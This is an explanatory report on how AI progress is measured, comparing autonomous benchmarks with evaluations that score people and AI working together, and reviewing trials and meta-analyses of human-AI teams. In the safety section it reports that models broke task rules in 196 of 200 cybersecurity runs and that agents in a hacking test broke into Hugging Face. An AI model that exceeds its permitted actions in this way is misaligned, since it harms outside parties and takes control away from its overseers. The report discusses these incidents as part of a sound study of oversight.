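# Measuring AI progress by how well systems assist people

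## What AI progress metrics reward now, and why some want others

A progress metric here means any score that developers, funders or buyers use to say that one AI system is better than another. Developers mostly report progress as scores such as the share of test questions a system answers correctly or its rank among rivals. In nearly all of these tests, the system works without human help. Several economists and AI researchers also want scores that rise when a person does better work with the system or has less to check and correct.

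### What a benchmark is and what a score does

Most progress metrics come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different systems face the same test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) divides the classic kind into four parts: a learning problem, a dataset split into one portion for training and another for evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is a standard example. The system learns from labelled digits, then identifies new ones, and the leaderboard ranks the results. Benchmarks can also involve people, and the definition in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of evaluation practice, expressly allows for interactions with a human in the loop.

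Researchers work on what they can measure. Machine learning researchers judge a new method largely by whether it beats the best previous score on a relevant benchmark, and work may lag where no benchmark exists. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) conjectures that AI systems still cannot keep learning over long periods partly because nobody has built a strong test of that ability, though this is hard to check.

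Developers can also use scores directly in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards its successes. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, points out that any task a program can grade can become a training environment. Laboratories train heavily on such tasks, so benchmark builders struggle to write gradable tests that do not overstate how well models do in ordinary work. A conversation where a person objects or changes her mind halfway is much harder for a program to grade.

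Leaderboard rank also correlates with commercial adoption, according to evidence that *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) repeats reports of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to top a single test. When Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026 on an index that both companies cite, the business press covered the change, as in PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. These commercial stakes give firms a reason to influence the test itself, which they can do without falsifying a number. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how whoever produces a benchmark can shape the result by choosing which capabilities to include, which failures to leave out and when to retire an unflattering item.

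Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, put the relation between score and effort into a formal model, which they adapt from the economics of incentive contracts. A designer publishes a score that is a weighted sum of test items. A laboratory then decides how much to spend on different kinds of training, so as to raise the score after allowing for cost and risk. An item with zero weight attracts no spending of its own in this model; it improves only if work on some other item happens to spill over. For a benchmark with a single item, the weight that serves society best is

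v = xw / (x + rs)

where w is what society gains from improvement on the item, x is how readily spending improves it, s is the noise in the score and r is the laboratory's aversion to risk. If the score is exact, s is zero and the designer should simply publish w. If rs is as large as x, the right weight is half of w, because a heavier one would load the laboratory with risk for too little return.

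The same researchers then audited OLMES, a standard collection of language-model tests, against a survey in which 1,500 workers rated which tasks they wanted AI to take over and where they wanted people to stay involved. Test items very rarely involved the activities that workers wanted improved, and the mathematics sets matched workers' preferences less well than other items did. The audit is limited because it estimates cost and noise from small models and, as Haupt and colleagues acknowledge, worker preferences leave out consumers, students and safety. But the usual practice of averaging all items equally is also a judgment about what matters, and few benchmark designers defend that judgment.

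### What the headline scores of 2026 record

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, reports how coding agents had changed the company's own research. An agent is a model inside software that lets it use tools and take one step after another. The paper's first finding is that agents working on their own now complete nearly half of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The estimated success rate on these tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

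The report also includes a crude measure of what the agents are worth to the people who work with them. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) both led instead with unattended completion, meaning work that a system finishes without human help after the initial instruction. Further down, Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegate, and TechRadar notes that apparently finished work can need substantial human correction. A completion rate does not include the time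 spent on that correction.

Product launches follow the same pattern. When OpenAI presented GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it compared the model with Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher at about 5% of the estimated cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A buyer would also have to count the wages of whoever checks the work.

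GDPx, a benchmark from the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, goes furthest in this direction. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design and law. They left out government and real estate because they think a measure of frontier progress should follow the fields where AI will have the most impact. Agents get up to eight hours for each task, and the best agent at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 12% of them, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). The ranking depended on which fields were counted. Opus 5.5 came first and GPT-6 Astra third across all eleven, but GPT-6 Astra came first when the three fields in which safety filters had hindered some models were excluded.

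The best-known measure of unattended completion is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours describe how hard the task is, not how long the system can run without supervision, as readers often assume. Agents usually finish much faster than the human would. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. None involves repeated exchanges with a person, so, as METR observes, the test could not show whether a model with a three-year horizon matched a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who does the whole job alone.

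### Assistive and autonomous use

Assistive AI helps a person do a task better and leaves the decisions to that person. Autonomous AI carries a task from instruction to result without a person stepping in. *Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026), which calls for testing people and AI systems together, describes four arrangements that can be placed along the range between the two: a programmer and a system write code together in real time, the system drafts a document that a person edits later, the system recommends a course of action and a person chooses, or the system decides and a person supervises.

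The same model can assist people or work on its own. Some of the researchers behind GPT-6.2 Astra described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Infobae reports that one of them had an idea that began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. OpenAI's coding agents also monitor training runs on their own, with a success rate of 79%. Use of Anthropic's models is similarly mixed. The company's automatic classification, cited by Kulveit and colleagues, counts 52% of tasks as augmenting a person, up from 47% in 2025. Whether AI assists people or works alone may therefore depend more on how it is used than on the system itself.

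### The economic motive

The main economic case for other metrics comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) starts from the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which a machine passes if nobody can tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson argues that machines that match people can replace them. Employers then need workers less, so workers' wages and bargaining power fall, while income and political influence pass to those who control the machines. The trap is that people who lose their leverage have no good way to win it back. Machines that let people do new things have the opposite effect, because the new value depends on those people. Brynjolfsson thinks such machines are also worth more. If someone had automated every job in ancient Greece, he argues, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and horse carts, but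 nothing near modern health.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) apply this to benchmarks in *Position*. They argue that evaluations direct research and that current ones commonly test systems with no people present. They therefore propose centaur evaluations, in which a person and an AI system solve the task together. Andreas Haupt says on the project's page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, "We self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily."

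The argument depends on a disputed distinction between replacing people and augmenting them. Brynjolfsson's main example of augmentation is Amazon, which reinvented bookselling instead of just replacing cashiers with robots. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) questions that example, calls the distinction vague and undertested, and attributes automation to economic incentives with deep roots in modern societies. Brynjolfsson concedes in a note to his essay that the distinction is clear in theory but trickier in practice, and he lists other forces that encourage automation. Labour is the largest cost in almost every company's budget, and in 2021 the top US federal tax rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains. A new benchmark would not change these incentives. Some work is also tedious, and workers would gladly hand it over. It is more convincing to argue only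 that benchmarks add to a push toward replacement that would exist without them.

### The safety motive

The safety case is about control. People can refuse an action if a system proposes it and waits, but they may learn what an autonomous system has done only afterwards. Tamindir reports that in one set of GDPx trials, the models broke at least one rule of their task in 196 of 200 cybersecurity runs. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI notes that its safety work grew faster after it responded to that incident.

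Kulveit and colleagues argue that benchmarks that set AI against people steer developers toward substitutes for human labour and thought, which risks gradually disempowering humanity. They expect tests of people and AI working as a team to reward habits that solo tests ignore, such as asking a question when an instruction is unclear. Their position paper includes no experiment in which a new benchmark changed what developers built. It also complicates their argument by noting that tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model helps someone design a biological weapon, already measure a person and an AI system as a team. A large gain is a bad result in these tests, since keeping a person in charge doesn't protect others if that person intends harm.

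OpenAI says it shares this concern for control but draws a different conclusion. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets out plans for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that would work under human supervision, and says that whether and how to proceed must depend on the ability to preserve human control. This approach allows autonomous systems and relies on supervising them, so how much supervision they need becomes a safety question.

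### Four candidates and a test

The proposals amount to four candidate metrics. Team uplift is how much better people perform with an AI system than without it. Reliability at high thresholds is whether a system succeeds often enough to be used where failures are serious. METR estimates that some tasks are worth automating only when the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. Verifiability is how easily a person can confirm that an output is correct. The fourth metric is how much oversight a task needs, meaning the approvals and corrections people give while the system works. Counting these interventions is not enough to measure oversight, because a system that needs half as many may fail in more complicated ways that each take longer to fix.

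Each of the four metrics gives a developer a reason to prefer a system that works with people only if a fully autonomous system would not also score best on it. A metric that fails this test may still be useful to a buyer or a safety team. Reliability seems to fail it, since a system that never makes mistakes gets the top score without anyone's help. Uplift can fail it too. Suppose a person scores 60 points alone and the system scores 95 alone. If the person simply hands in the system's answers, the uplift is 35 points even though the person has contributed nothing.

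## Scoring the human and the AI as a team

Uplift compares the team only with the person working alone, so a person who hands in the system's answers unchanged gets a large uplift. To see what the person added, an evaluator also needs the system's score on the same task without the person, and a record of the time and computing used for each result. The centaur evaluations that Haupt and Brynjolfsson propose can include all of these measurements.

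### The parts of a centaur evaluation

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which hosts the project, lists three required parts: a human, an interface and a scoring rule. The designer decides who takes part and how much training they may have. One test might let each developer bring its own expert users, while another might draw everyone from the same pool of crowd workers. The interface determines what the person and the model can see and do, and how they submit their answer. The scoring rule defines success and can limit time and tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Designers may also keep transcripts to find out why a team failed and to teach other users how the better teams worked.

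These evaluations can use existing infrastructure. Crowd-work platforms can supply participants, companies can compare two models inside a live product, and competition sites can run leaderboards for teams. Adding people to an existing benchmark costs less than designing new tasks for joint work, but the new tasks may resemble real jobs more closely. The lab says its own centaur evaluations are still in preparation, so the results so far come from other groups.

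The lab summarises a centaur evaluation with a production function, the formula economists use to relate a firm's output to its capital and labour:

Y = f(K, L)

K is the computing budget, measured for example in tokens, L is the number of minutes of human time, and Y is the score. Each model has its own function f, where Y = f(K, L). Setting K to zero gives the human-only baseline f(0, L), the person's score after L minutes without AI, and setting L to zero gives the AI-only baseline f(K, 0). The team's score f(K, L) uses the same K and L as the baselines, because a team with more time or computing than either party had alone may score higher for that reason and not because the two work well together.

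### Uplift, synergy and the value of a minute

Uplift is the team's score minus the human-only score, f(K, L) − f(0, L). Synergy is the team's score minus the higher of the two solo scores. Suppose a person scores 50 out of 100 alone, a model scores 70 alone, and together they score 75. Uplift is then 25 and synergy is 5. With a stronger model that scores 90 alone, the team scores 88, so uplift rises to 38 while synergy falls to −2.

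| Case | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Uplift | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50 | 70 | 75 | 25 | 5 |
| Stronger model | 50 | 90 | 88 | 38 | −2 |
| Stronger model, restricted when alone | 50 | 60 | 88 | 38 | 28 |
| First model, person out of practice | 40 | 70 | 75 | 35 | 5 |

With the stronger model, uplift rises from 25 to 38 even though the person now makes the result slightly worse, perhaps by overruling correct answers. A leaderboard based on uplift would count this as progress in assistance, but an employer who looked at synergy would see that the model does better on this task without the person.

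Synergy, unlike uplift, can therefore distinguish a good assistant from a good replacement. A person can add nothing to a system that scores 100 alone, so its synergy is at most zero, and it ranks below any system whose team gains something from working together. But synergy also penalises ability, because it can't exceed 100 minus the AI-only score, and that limit falls as the model gets better at working alone.

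It also gives developers an easy way to cheat. In the third row, the developer has made the stronger model stop and wait for approval at steps it could have handled. The model's score when working alone drops to 60 while the team still scores 88, so synergy rises from −2 to 28. A shorter time limit or fewer tools in the AI-only test would have the same effect without any change to the model. Evaluators could prevent this by using the best system from any developer, in its best configuration, as the AI-only baseline.

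The human-only baseline has a different weakness, which is that it can fall as people come to rely on AI. *cyborg evals*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that almost all software engineers now depend heavily on language models, so an engineer who works without one is slower than engineers were before these models existed. In the last row of the table, the person has lost practice and scores 40 alone, so uplift rises by ten points with no improvement in the AI. Synergy stays at 5 because the AI alone still scores higher than the person alone.

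The production function also gives the marginal value of a human minute, ∂f/∂L, which is the change in the team's score from one more minute of the person's time with computing held fixed. If the first team scores 75 after 20 minutes of human time and 77 after 30, each extra minute adds about 0.2 points. An employer can compare that gain with the wage. The average over a whole session is less useful, because a person might make nearly all of their contribution in the first few minutes by correcting an instruction the AI misread.

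A high marginal value for a minute of human time isn't always a good sign, however. It may mean that the person contributes knowledge the model lacks, or that the model leaves simple mistakes for the person to fix. A developer could raise this value by having the model leave more simple mistakes, so the value is informative only alongside the team's total score.

### Measuring more than the result

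Uplift and synergy can both be high while the person understands less and less of the work. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want evaluators to measure three groups of outcomes. Team task performance covers the quality and novelty of the results, the time and resources they take, and how stable they are when conditions change. Human-centric outcomes cover the person's satisfaction, learning, mental effort and sense of control, and whether the person relies on the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Collaborative fluency includes how much communication the work needs, how well the person and the AI understand each other, and how quickly they recover from mistakes.

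The weights would depend on the kind of work. For joint coding, Kulveit and colleagues would give priority to smooth turn-taking, and for shared writing, to how much a draft improves and how easy it is to revise. For supervision, they would measure how many errors the person catches and whether they stay attentive over time. This flexibility also lets a developer choose the weights that make its product look best.

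The proposed scheme keeps solo tests as one of three tiers: standalone benchmarks for quick, cheap screening; substitutes for human participants while developers try out designs; and trials with real people for systems close to deployment or for new fields that have no team baseline yet. Self-driving cars show why several tiers are useful. A car must pass tests on its own, but it will also share the road with human drivers and rely on people who monitor the fleet.

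For a first trial, Kulveit and colleagues suggest real GitHub issues, which are bug reports and requests that users file with open-source software projects. The trial would have four conditions:

- a developer working alone
- an AI system working alone
- a developer and a system working together in real time
- a developer and a system taking turns, each working separately

The researchers would count resolved issues, judge the code by its test coverage and by whether reviewers accept it, and record the time taken. They would check how often developers accept or override the AI's suggestions, and how often they are right to do so. Developers would also solve a separate set of problems without help before and after the session.

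With both solo conditions, the trial would measure uplift and synergy for each way of working together. The unassisted problems would show whether a person is learning or losing practice, which uplift and synergy don't measure. Some developers are much better than others at working with AI, so a model might still look like a poor assistant only because its test group was inexperienced. Kulveit and colleagues think researchers should learn to measure that skill first.

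Trust, mental effort and shared understanding are the hardest qualities to measure on a leaderboard. Existing methods need questionnaires, trained observers or participants who describe their thoughts aloud, and these don't work with hundreds of remote and often anonymous submissions. Evaluators would have to infer these qualities from logs instead. Kulveit and colleagues warn against training a model to improve a signal from the logs before showing that the signal measures the intended quality. If a benchmark scored models by how many clarifying questions they asked, for instance, a model could score well by asking needless ones.

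### Tasks built to need both parties

The fullest implementation so far, *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), uses 45 coding task templates meant to defeat a coding agent working alone and to slow down a person working alone. The templates cover software development, machine learning and data science at three levels of difficulty. They hide an ordinary programming problem behind vague requirements, diagrams, poorly documented old code or a business's own rules to stop the AI. They also include repetitive code and methods that programming courses rarely teach, so that people will want help.

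A template entered the benchmark only if AI systems failed nearly all the tasks generated from it. A widely used commercial model could solve at most one of 20 tasks, and each of a group of leading coding models could solve at most one of another 10.

Luo and colleagues then recruited 45 computer science students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each attempted two tasks alone and two with Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers chose students partly because they still write code unaided in exams, which makes the human-only baseline more credible than it might be for working engineers. The researchers also ran Copilot without a person on 450 fixed tasks, then repeated the runs with a researcher who corrected procedural failures but didn't help with the problem itself.

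| Condition | Passed every check | Average share of checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 18.89% | 33.53% |
| AI alone | 0.67% | 19.23% |
| AI alone, procedural failures fixed | 2.89% | 30.13% |
| Team | 31.11% | 50.27% |

Participants succeeded in 17 of 90 attempts alone and 28 of 90 with Copilot, an uplift of 12.2 percentage points. Synergy is also 12.2 points, because people working alone did much better than Copilot working alone. In a statistical test comparing each participant's results with and without Copilot, the probability of so consistent a difference arising by chance was below 1%. The gain was largest on hard tasks, where the pass rate rose from 6.7% to 23.3%, but that is a rise from only two successes to seven in 30 attempts.

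The second column shows how much the scoring rule matters. If a solution must pass every check, the AI looks almost useless on its own. With partial credit and its procedural failures fixed, it comes within four points of the unaided programmers, though the team is still well ahead of both. The team also used about 2.2 million tokens per task, compared with 0.5 million for the AI alone. More attempts would probably not have closed the gap between the AI and the team, since Claude Sonnet 4 solved only 3.11% of tasks with ten attempts at each.

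The synergy is real for these tasks, but it is weak evidence about coding in general. Luo and colleagues selected templates that AI systems could not solve, so the AI-only score had to be close to zero and almost any benefit from Copilot would appear as synergy. Selecting tasks this way is reasonable for studying collaboration, but it is a poor way to estimate how often work needs collaboration.

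The benchmark also dates quickly. It used the AI systems that Copilot supported in July 2025, which did not include GPT-5, and coding agents have improved greatly since. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that whether a task needs a person depends on the model, and that better agents may solve some of these tasks alone. They see this as a way to track the shifting boundary between what agents can do alone and what they can do with people. But to keep testing teams, the benchmark would need new tasks whenever models could solve the old ones alone.

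Participants' accounts suggest that the AI contributed to planning as well as writing code. About half, including 12 of the 15 best performers, said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI proposed, such as another algorithm or software library. The person still decided whether to accept the idea, and a pass rate doesn't measure how well they made that decision.

### Paid jobs with a round of feedback

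CentaurEval's tasks are artificial, whereas *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 322 jobs that clients had paid for on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. The researchers chose only simple, well-defined jobs, in areas including translation, data entry, engineering and financial planning. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job. An agent completed a job only if it met every criterion the experts had marked as critical or important.

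An agent first did the job alone. If it failed, an expert commented on each criterion and the agent tried again.

| Model | Completed alone | Completed after feedback | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 14.0 |

With feedback, agents completed between 18% and 23% of the failed jobs they tried again. In the production function, this gain is f(K, L) − f(K, 0), or how much the person improves the AI's results. The comparison doesn't include freelancers working alone, so it can't be used to calculate uplift or synergy. That omission matters because freelancers had already completed all these jobs well enough to be paid. If their work would also have met most of the experts' criteria, a team that completes half the jobs has strongly negative synergy.

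Ranking models by their gain would also mislead a buyer. GPT-5 gained the most from expert feedback, with a relative improvement of 71% against 29% for Claude Sonnet 4, partly because it had failed more jobs to begin with. Claude Sonnet 4 completed far more jobs both before and after the feedback.

Some of the gain may not come from human judgment. The agents had one attempt alone and two with feedback, and a second attempt without comments might also have succeeded on some of the failed jobs. The expert's comments followed the same criteria that decided the final score, so the agent learned exactly where it had lost marks. An ordinary client rarely gives such precise instructions. Yi and colleagues work for Upwork, which earns money when clients hire people.

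Their most useful addition is a way to decide when human help is worth paying for. Let s be the chance of success, c the cost, and V the value of a finished job. The expected net value of any way of working is sV − c. Human feedback pays for itself once V exceeds

V* = (c₂ − c₁) / (s₂ − s₁)

where 1 stands for the agent alone and 2 for the agent with feedback. Suppose the expert's time adds $15 to the cost. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate rises by 0.115, so V* is about $130. For a $50 job the client should let the agent try alone and accept the risk, while for a $500 job the feedback is a bargain. The formula counts a failed job as worth nothing, so it understates the case for a person wherever a failure does damage. It also assumes that the client can tell whether the job succeeded, which may itself take expert time.

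### A weaker model in place of the worker

Human participants are expensive, and one recent benchmark uses a language model in their place. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, August 2026) compared how well models do work themselves with how well they help a deliberately weaker model do it. Across seven tasks drawn from real work, each model first produced the finished work directly. In a separate condition, it wrote guidance for the weaker model, which then produced the work. A panel of language models compared the results in pairs without knowing which system had made them, and the researchers repeated the procedure ten times.

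The models' rankings by how well they did the work and by how much their guidance helped were only modestly correlated. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the work best did not give the most helpful guidance. Guidance often made the weaker model do worse. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no guidance than with guidance from any of the models, and averaged over all the tasks, only one model's guidance was better than none.

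Of the three benchmarks, CentaurBench gives the most direct evidence that solo scores are a poor guide to assistance. UpBench's results suggest the opposite, since Claude Sonnet 4 led both before and after feedback. But UpBench tested how well a model uses an expert's advice, while CentaurBench tested how well a model advises a weaker worker. A buyer who wants a tool for novices would learn more from CentaurBench.

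Wongchamcharoen and colleagues intend their framework to cover help for people as well as for other models, but using a language model as the worker leaves much of the help for people untested. A person might ignore the guidance, ask what a sentence means, notice that it does not fit the client, or follow it only because it sounds confident. An accountant might easily understand guidance that confuses a weak model, or find guidance that suits the model far too long to read. The benchmark also cannot measure how long a person spends, whether she learns anything, or whether she could defend the result afterwards.

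Replacing the human with a less capable model also removes the worker's private knowledge. An accountant may know that a client always pays late, or that last year's figures contain an error, neither of which a general-purpose model could know. Such knowledge might make a human worker worth keeping once the AI can do the rest of the job. The substitution can still show whether one model writes useful instructions for another.

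## What trials of human-AI teams have found

In CentaurEval, programmers and AI together did better than either did alone, but Luo and colleagues had picked tasks that AI systems could not do. Researchers have tested people and AI together in hundreds of other experiments, on work from medical diagnosis to writing. On average, people in these experiments did better with AI than without it, but the team did worse than the better of the two alone.

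### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, so the review covers both uplift and synergy. The experiments used different scales, such as accuracy, error and quality. The reviewers therefore converted each difference into a common unit called Hedges' g:

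g = J(M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ is the team's average score, M₂ is the average score it is compared with, s is the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread around their average), and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. If people working alone average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.5 means that teams average about 65. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

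The same three researchers published a successor, *AutoAnalysis*, in October 2026 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It uses AI agents to find papers, decide which ones qualify, extract the numbers and repeat the search on a schedule. The new review includes only peer-reviewed experiments with generative AI, while the earlier one covered mostly older kinds of system.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
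|---|---|---|
| Results comparing the team with the person alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Average g against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Results comparing the team with the better member | 370 | 171 |
| Average g against the better member | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two reviews share almost no studies, so the second is a real check on the first. Its weakness is that it relied on automation, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. A model from another company then checked separate samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on which abstracts to keep and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These results are reassuring about the figures, but models from different companies can still misread a paper in the same way.

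Neither average predicts what will happen in a particular workplace. I², the estimated share of variation between results that reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, is above 92% for every average in the table. Some teams therefore far outperformed their better member, while others did far worse. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the 2026 deficit shrank from −0.35 to −0.20.

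The 2026 figures for uplift and synergy also come from different sets of studies. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so most of the evidence that AI helps people can't show whether the team did better than the AI would have by itself. Researchers may be more likely to test the AI alone on tasks it could plausibly finish, such as choosing a diagnosis, and the synergy figure excludes tasks that neither the person nor the AI can do alone. Chance also makes synergy look slightly worse than it is, because when the person and the AI are about equally good, the higher of their two scores, which the team is compared with, is probably partly due to luck.

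### Which member is stronger

In the 2024 review, synergy depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Teams beat both when people outperformed the AI, with an average g of 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, teams fell short of the AI by 0.54, but uplift was large, at 0.74, because people had more to gain from a better adviser. The invented example in the previous section, in which a stronger model raised uplift and pushed synergy below zero, therefore resembles the usual experimental result.

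Two tasks from one research group show the difference. Both used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who know a subject well also know when to trust their own judgment over the AI's. Participants asked to spot fake reviews could barely tell them from real ones, so they were also poor judges of the AI's advice. This explanation is a guess, but it matters for most of the evidence because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems reviewed.

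Results also varied by task, with teams showing losses on decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), and gains on creative tasks with open-ended answers (g = 0.19). The gain comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. In most decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person picked one. When writing a document, they can divide the work more usefully, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine passages.

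Only three experiments in the 2024 review assigned the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In the 2026 review, which has more such experiments, dividing the work was associated with higher uplift and higher synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this association as a hypothesis to test, because they compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

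### When a team can beat its better member

If a person and an AI give the same answer, combining the answers adds nothing. A team can usually gain only where the two disagree, and how often they disagree depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, write the chance that both are wrong about a yes-or-no question as

P(both wrong) = eₕeₘ + ρ√(eₕ(1 − eₕ)eₘ(1 − eₘ))

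where eₕ and eₘ are the error rates of the human and the machine, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. With unrelated errors, ρ is zero, both are wrong on 4% of cases, and they disagree on 32%. A perfect judge of those disagreements would bring the team to 96%. If ρ is 0.75, both are wrong on 16% of cases and disagree on only 8%, so even a perfect judge could reach only 84%.

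Real teams have no perfect judge to settle their disagreements, and tossing a coin would leave the team at 80%, the same as each member alone. Following the more confident member can help, but only if that member is right more often. The ability to be surer of right answers than of wrong ones is called metacognitive sensitivity. Guo and colleagues argue that above some level of error correlation, no rule that uses only the two answers and their confidence levels can beat the better member.

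The exact limit is less well supported than the general idea. The paper's simple formula sets the limit at roughly the members' own accuracy and holds only when that accuracy is close to 50%, but the paper illustrates it with members who are right 80% of the time. The paper also states that higher accuracy makes a successful team harder to achieve, while the formula implies that the limit loosens as accuracy rises. The theory also leaves out conversations in which the parties arrive at an answer neither had at first, though many people use chatbots this way.

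Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give a condition that needs no assumptions about confidence. Suppose the team keeps every answer on which the person and the AI agree. It then beats both members if, and only if, two things are true:

- when the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more than half the time
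- when it sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more than half the time

Compared with accepting all the AI's answers, each correct override adds one right answer and each mistaken override removes one.

Campagner and colleagues checked the condition against seven medical studies. In one, clinicians watched short endoscopy videos, judged the risk of gastrointestinal bleeding, saw a simulated AI's output and then made a final decision. Their disagreements with the AI ended as follows.

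| Final decision | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician kept own answer | 410 | 649 |
| Clinician switched to the AI's answer | 376 | 75 |

The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own and 78% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 83% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, switching to its answer usually helped, but most of the answers they kept were wrong. They had some ability to tell when to keep their answers: their initial answers were right in 32% of all disagreements and in 39% of those where they didn't switch. But to beat the AI alone, they needed that second figure to be above 50%, which is hard when the AI is right in about two-thirds of all disagreements.

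Teams outperformed both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in three of the seven studies. In all three, the clinicians were more accurate than the AI, though by only one point in one study. In the other four, the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a dominance trap and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But by their own counts, clinicians in those four studies kept their own answer in most disagreements and would have scored higher by accepting the AI's answer more often. Encouraging them to override the AI more would probably make those teams worse.

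### Sixteen developers who thought they were faster

Most of these experiments score the quality of an answer. For programmers, the question is often how long the work takes. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured this on real work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years and were paid $150 an hour.

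Each developer listed bug fixes, features and other tasks that the project needed, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use generative AI. When it was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours and reported their time, including any changes that reviewers asked for.

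Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists a 38% cut.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks tracked the actual times fairly well, with correlations around 0.6, but they were wrong about whether AI would shorten the tasks. In screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting the system, waiting for it, checking its output or doing nothing visible on screen. Waiting took only 4% of their time, so faster models alone would not have removed the slowdown.

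Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found support for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI. They knew their projects so well that they needed little help, and the projects were large and complicated. The AI was also unreliable, as developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The evidence for each cause is suggestive at best, because 16 developers are too few to split into groups. A newcomer to a small project might well have saved time with the same tools.

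Other trials found gains. Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 engineers at Google the same programming task and estimated that AI cut their time by about 21%, with wide uncertainty (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (Exame, 2026) describes three randomised trials at companies, with 4,867 developers in total. Those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. The less experienced developers gained most, which fits the idea that the developers in Becker's study had little to learn from the AI.

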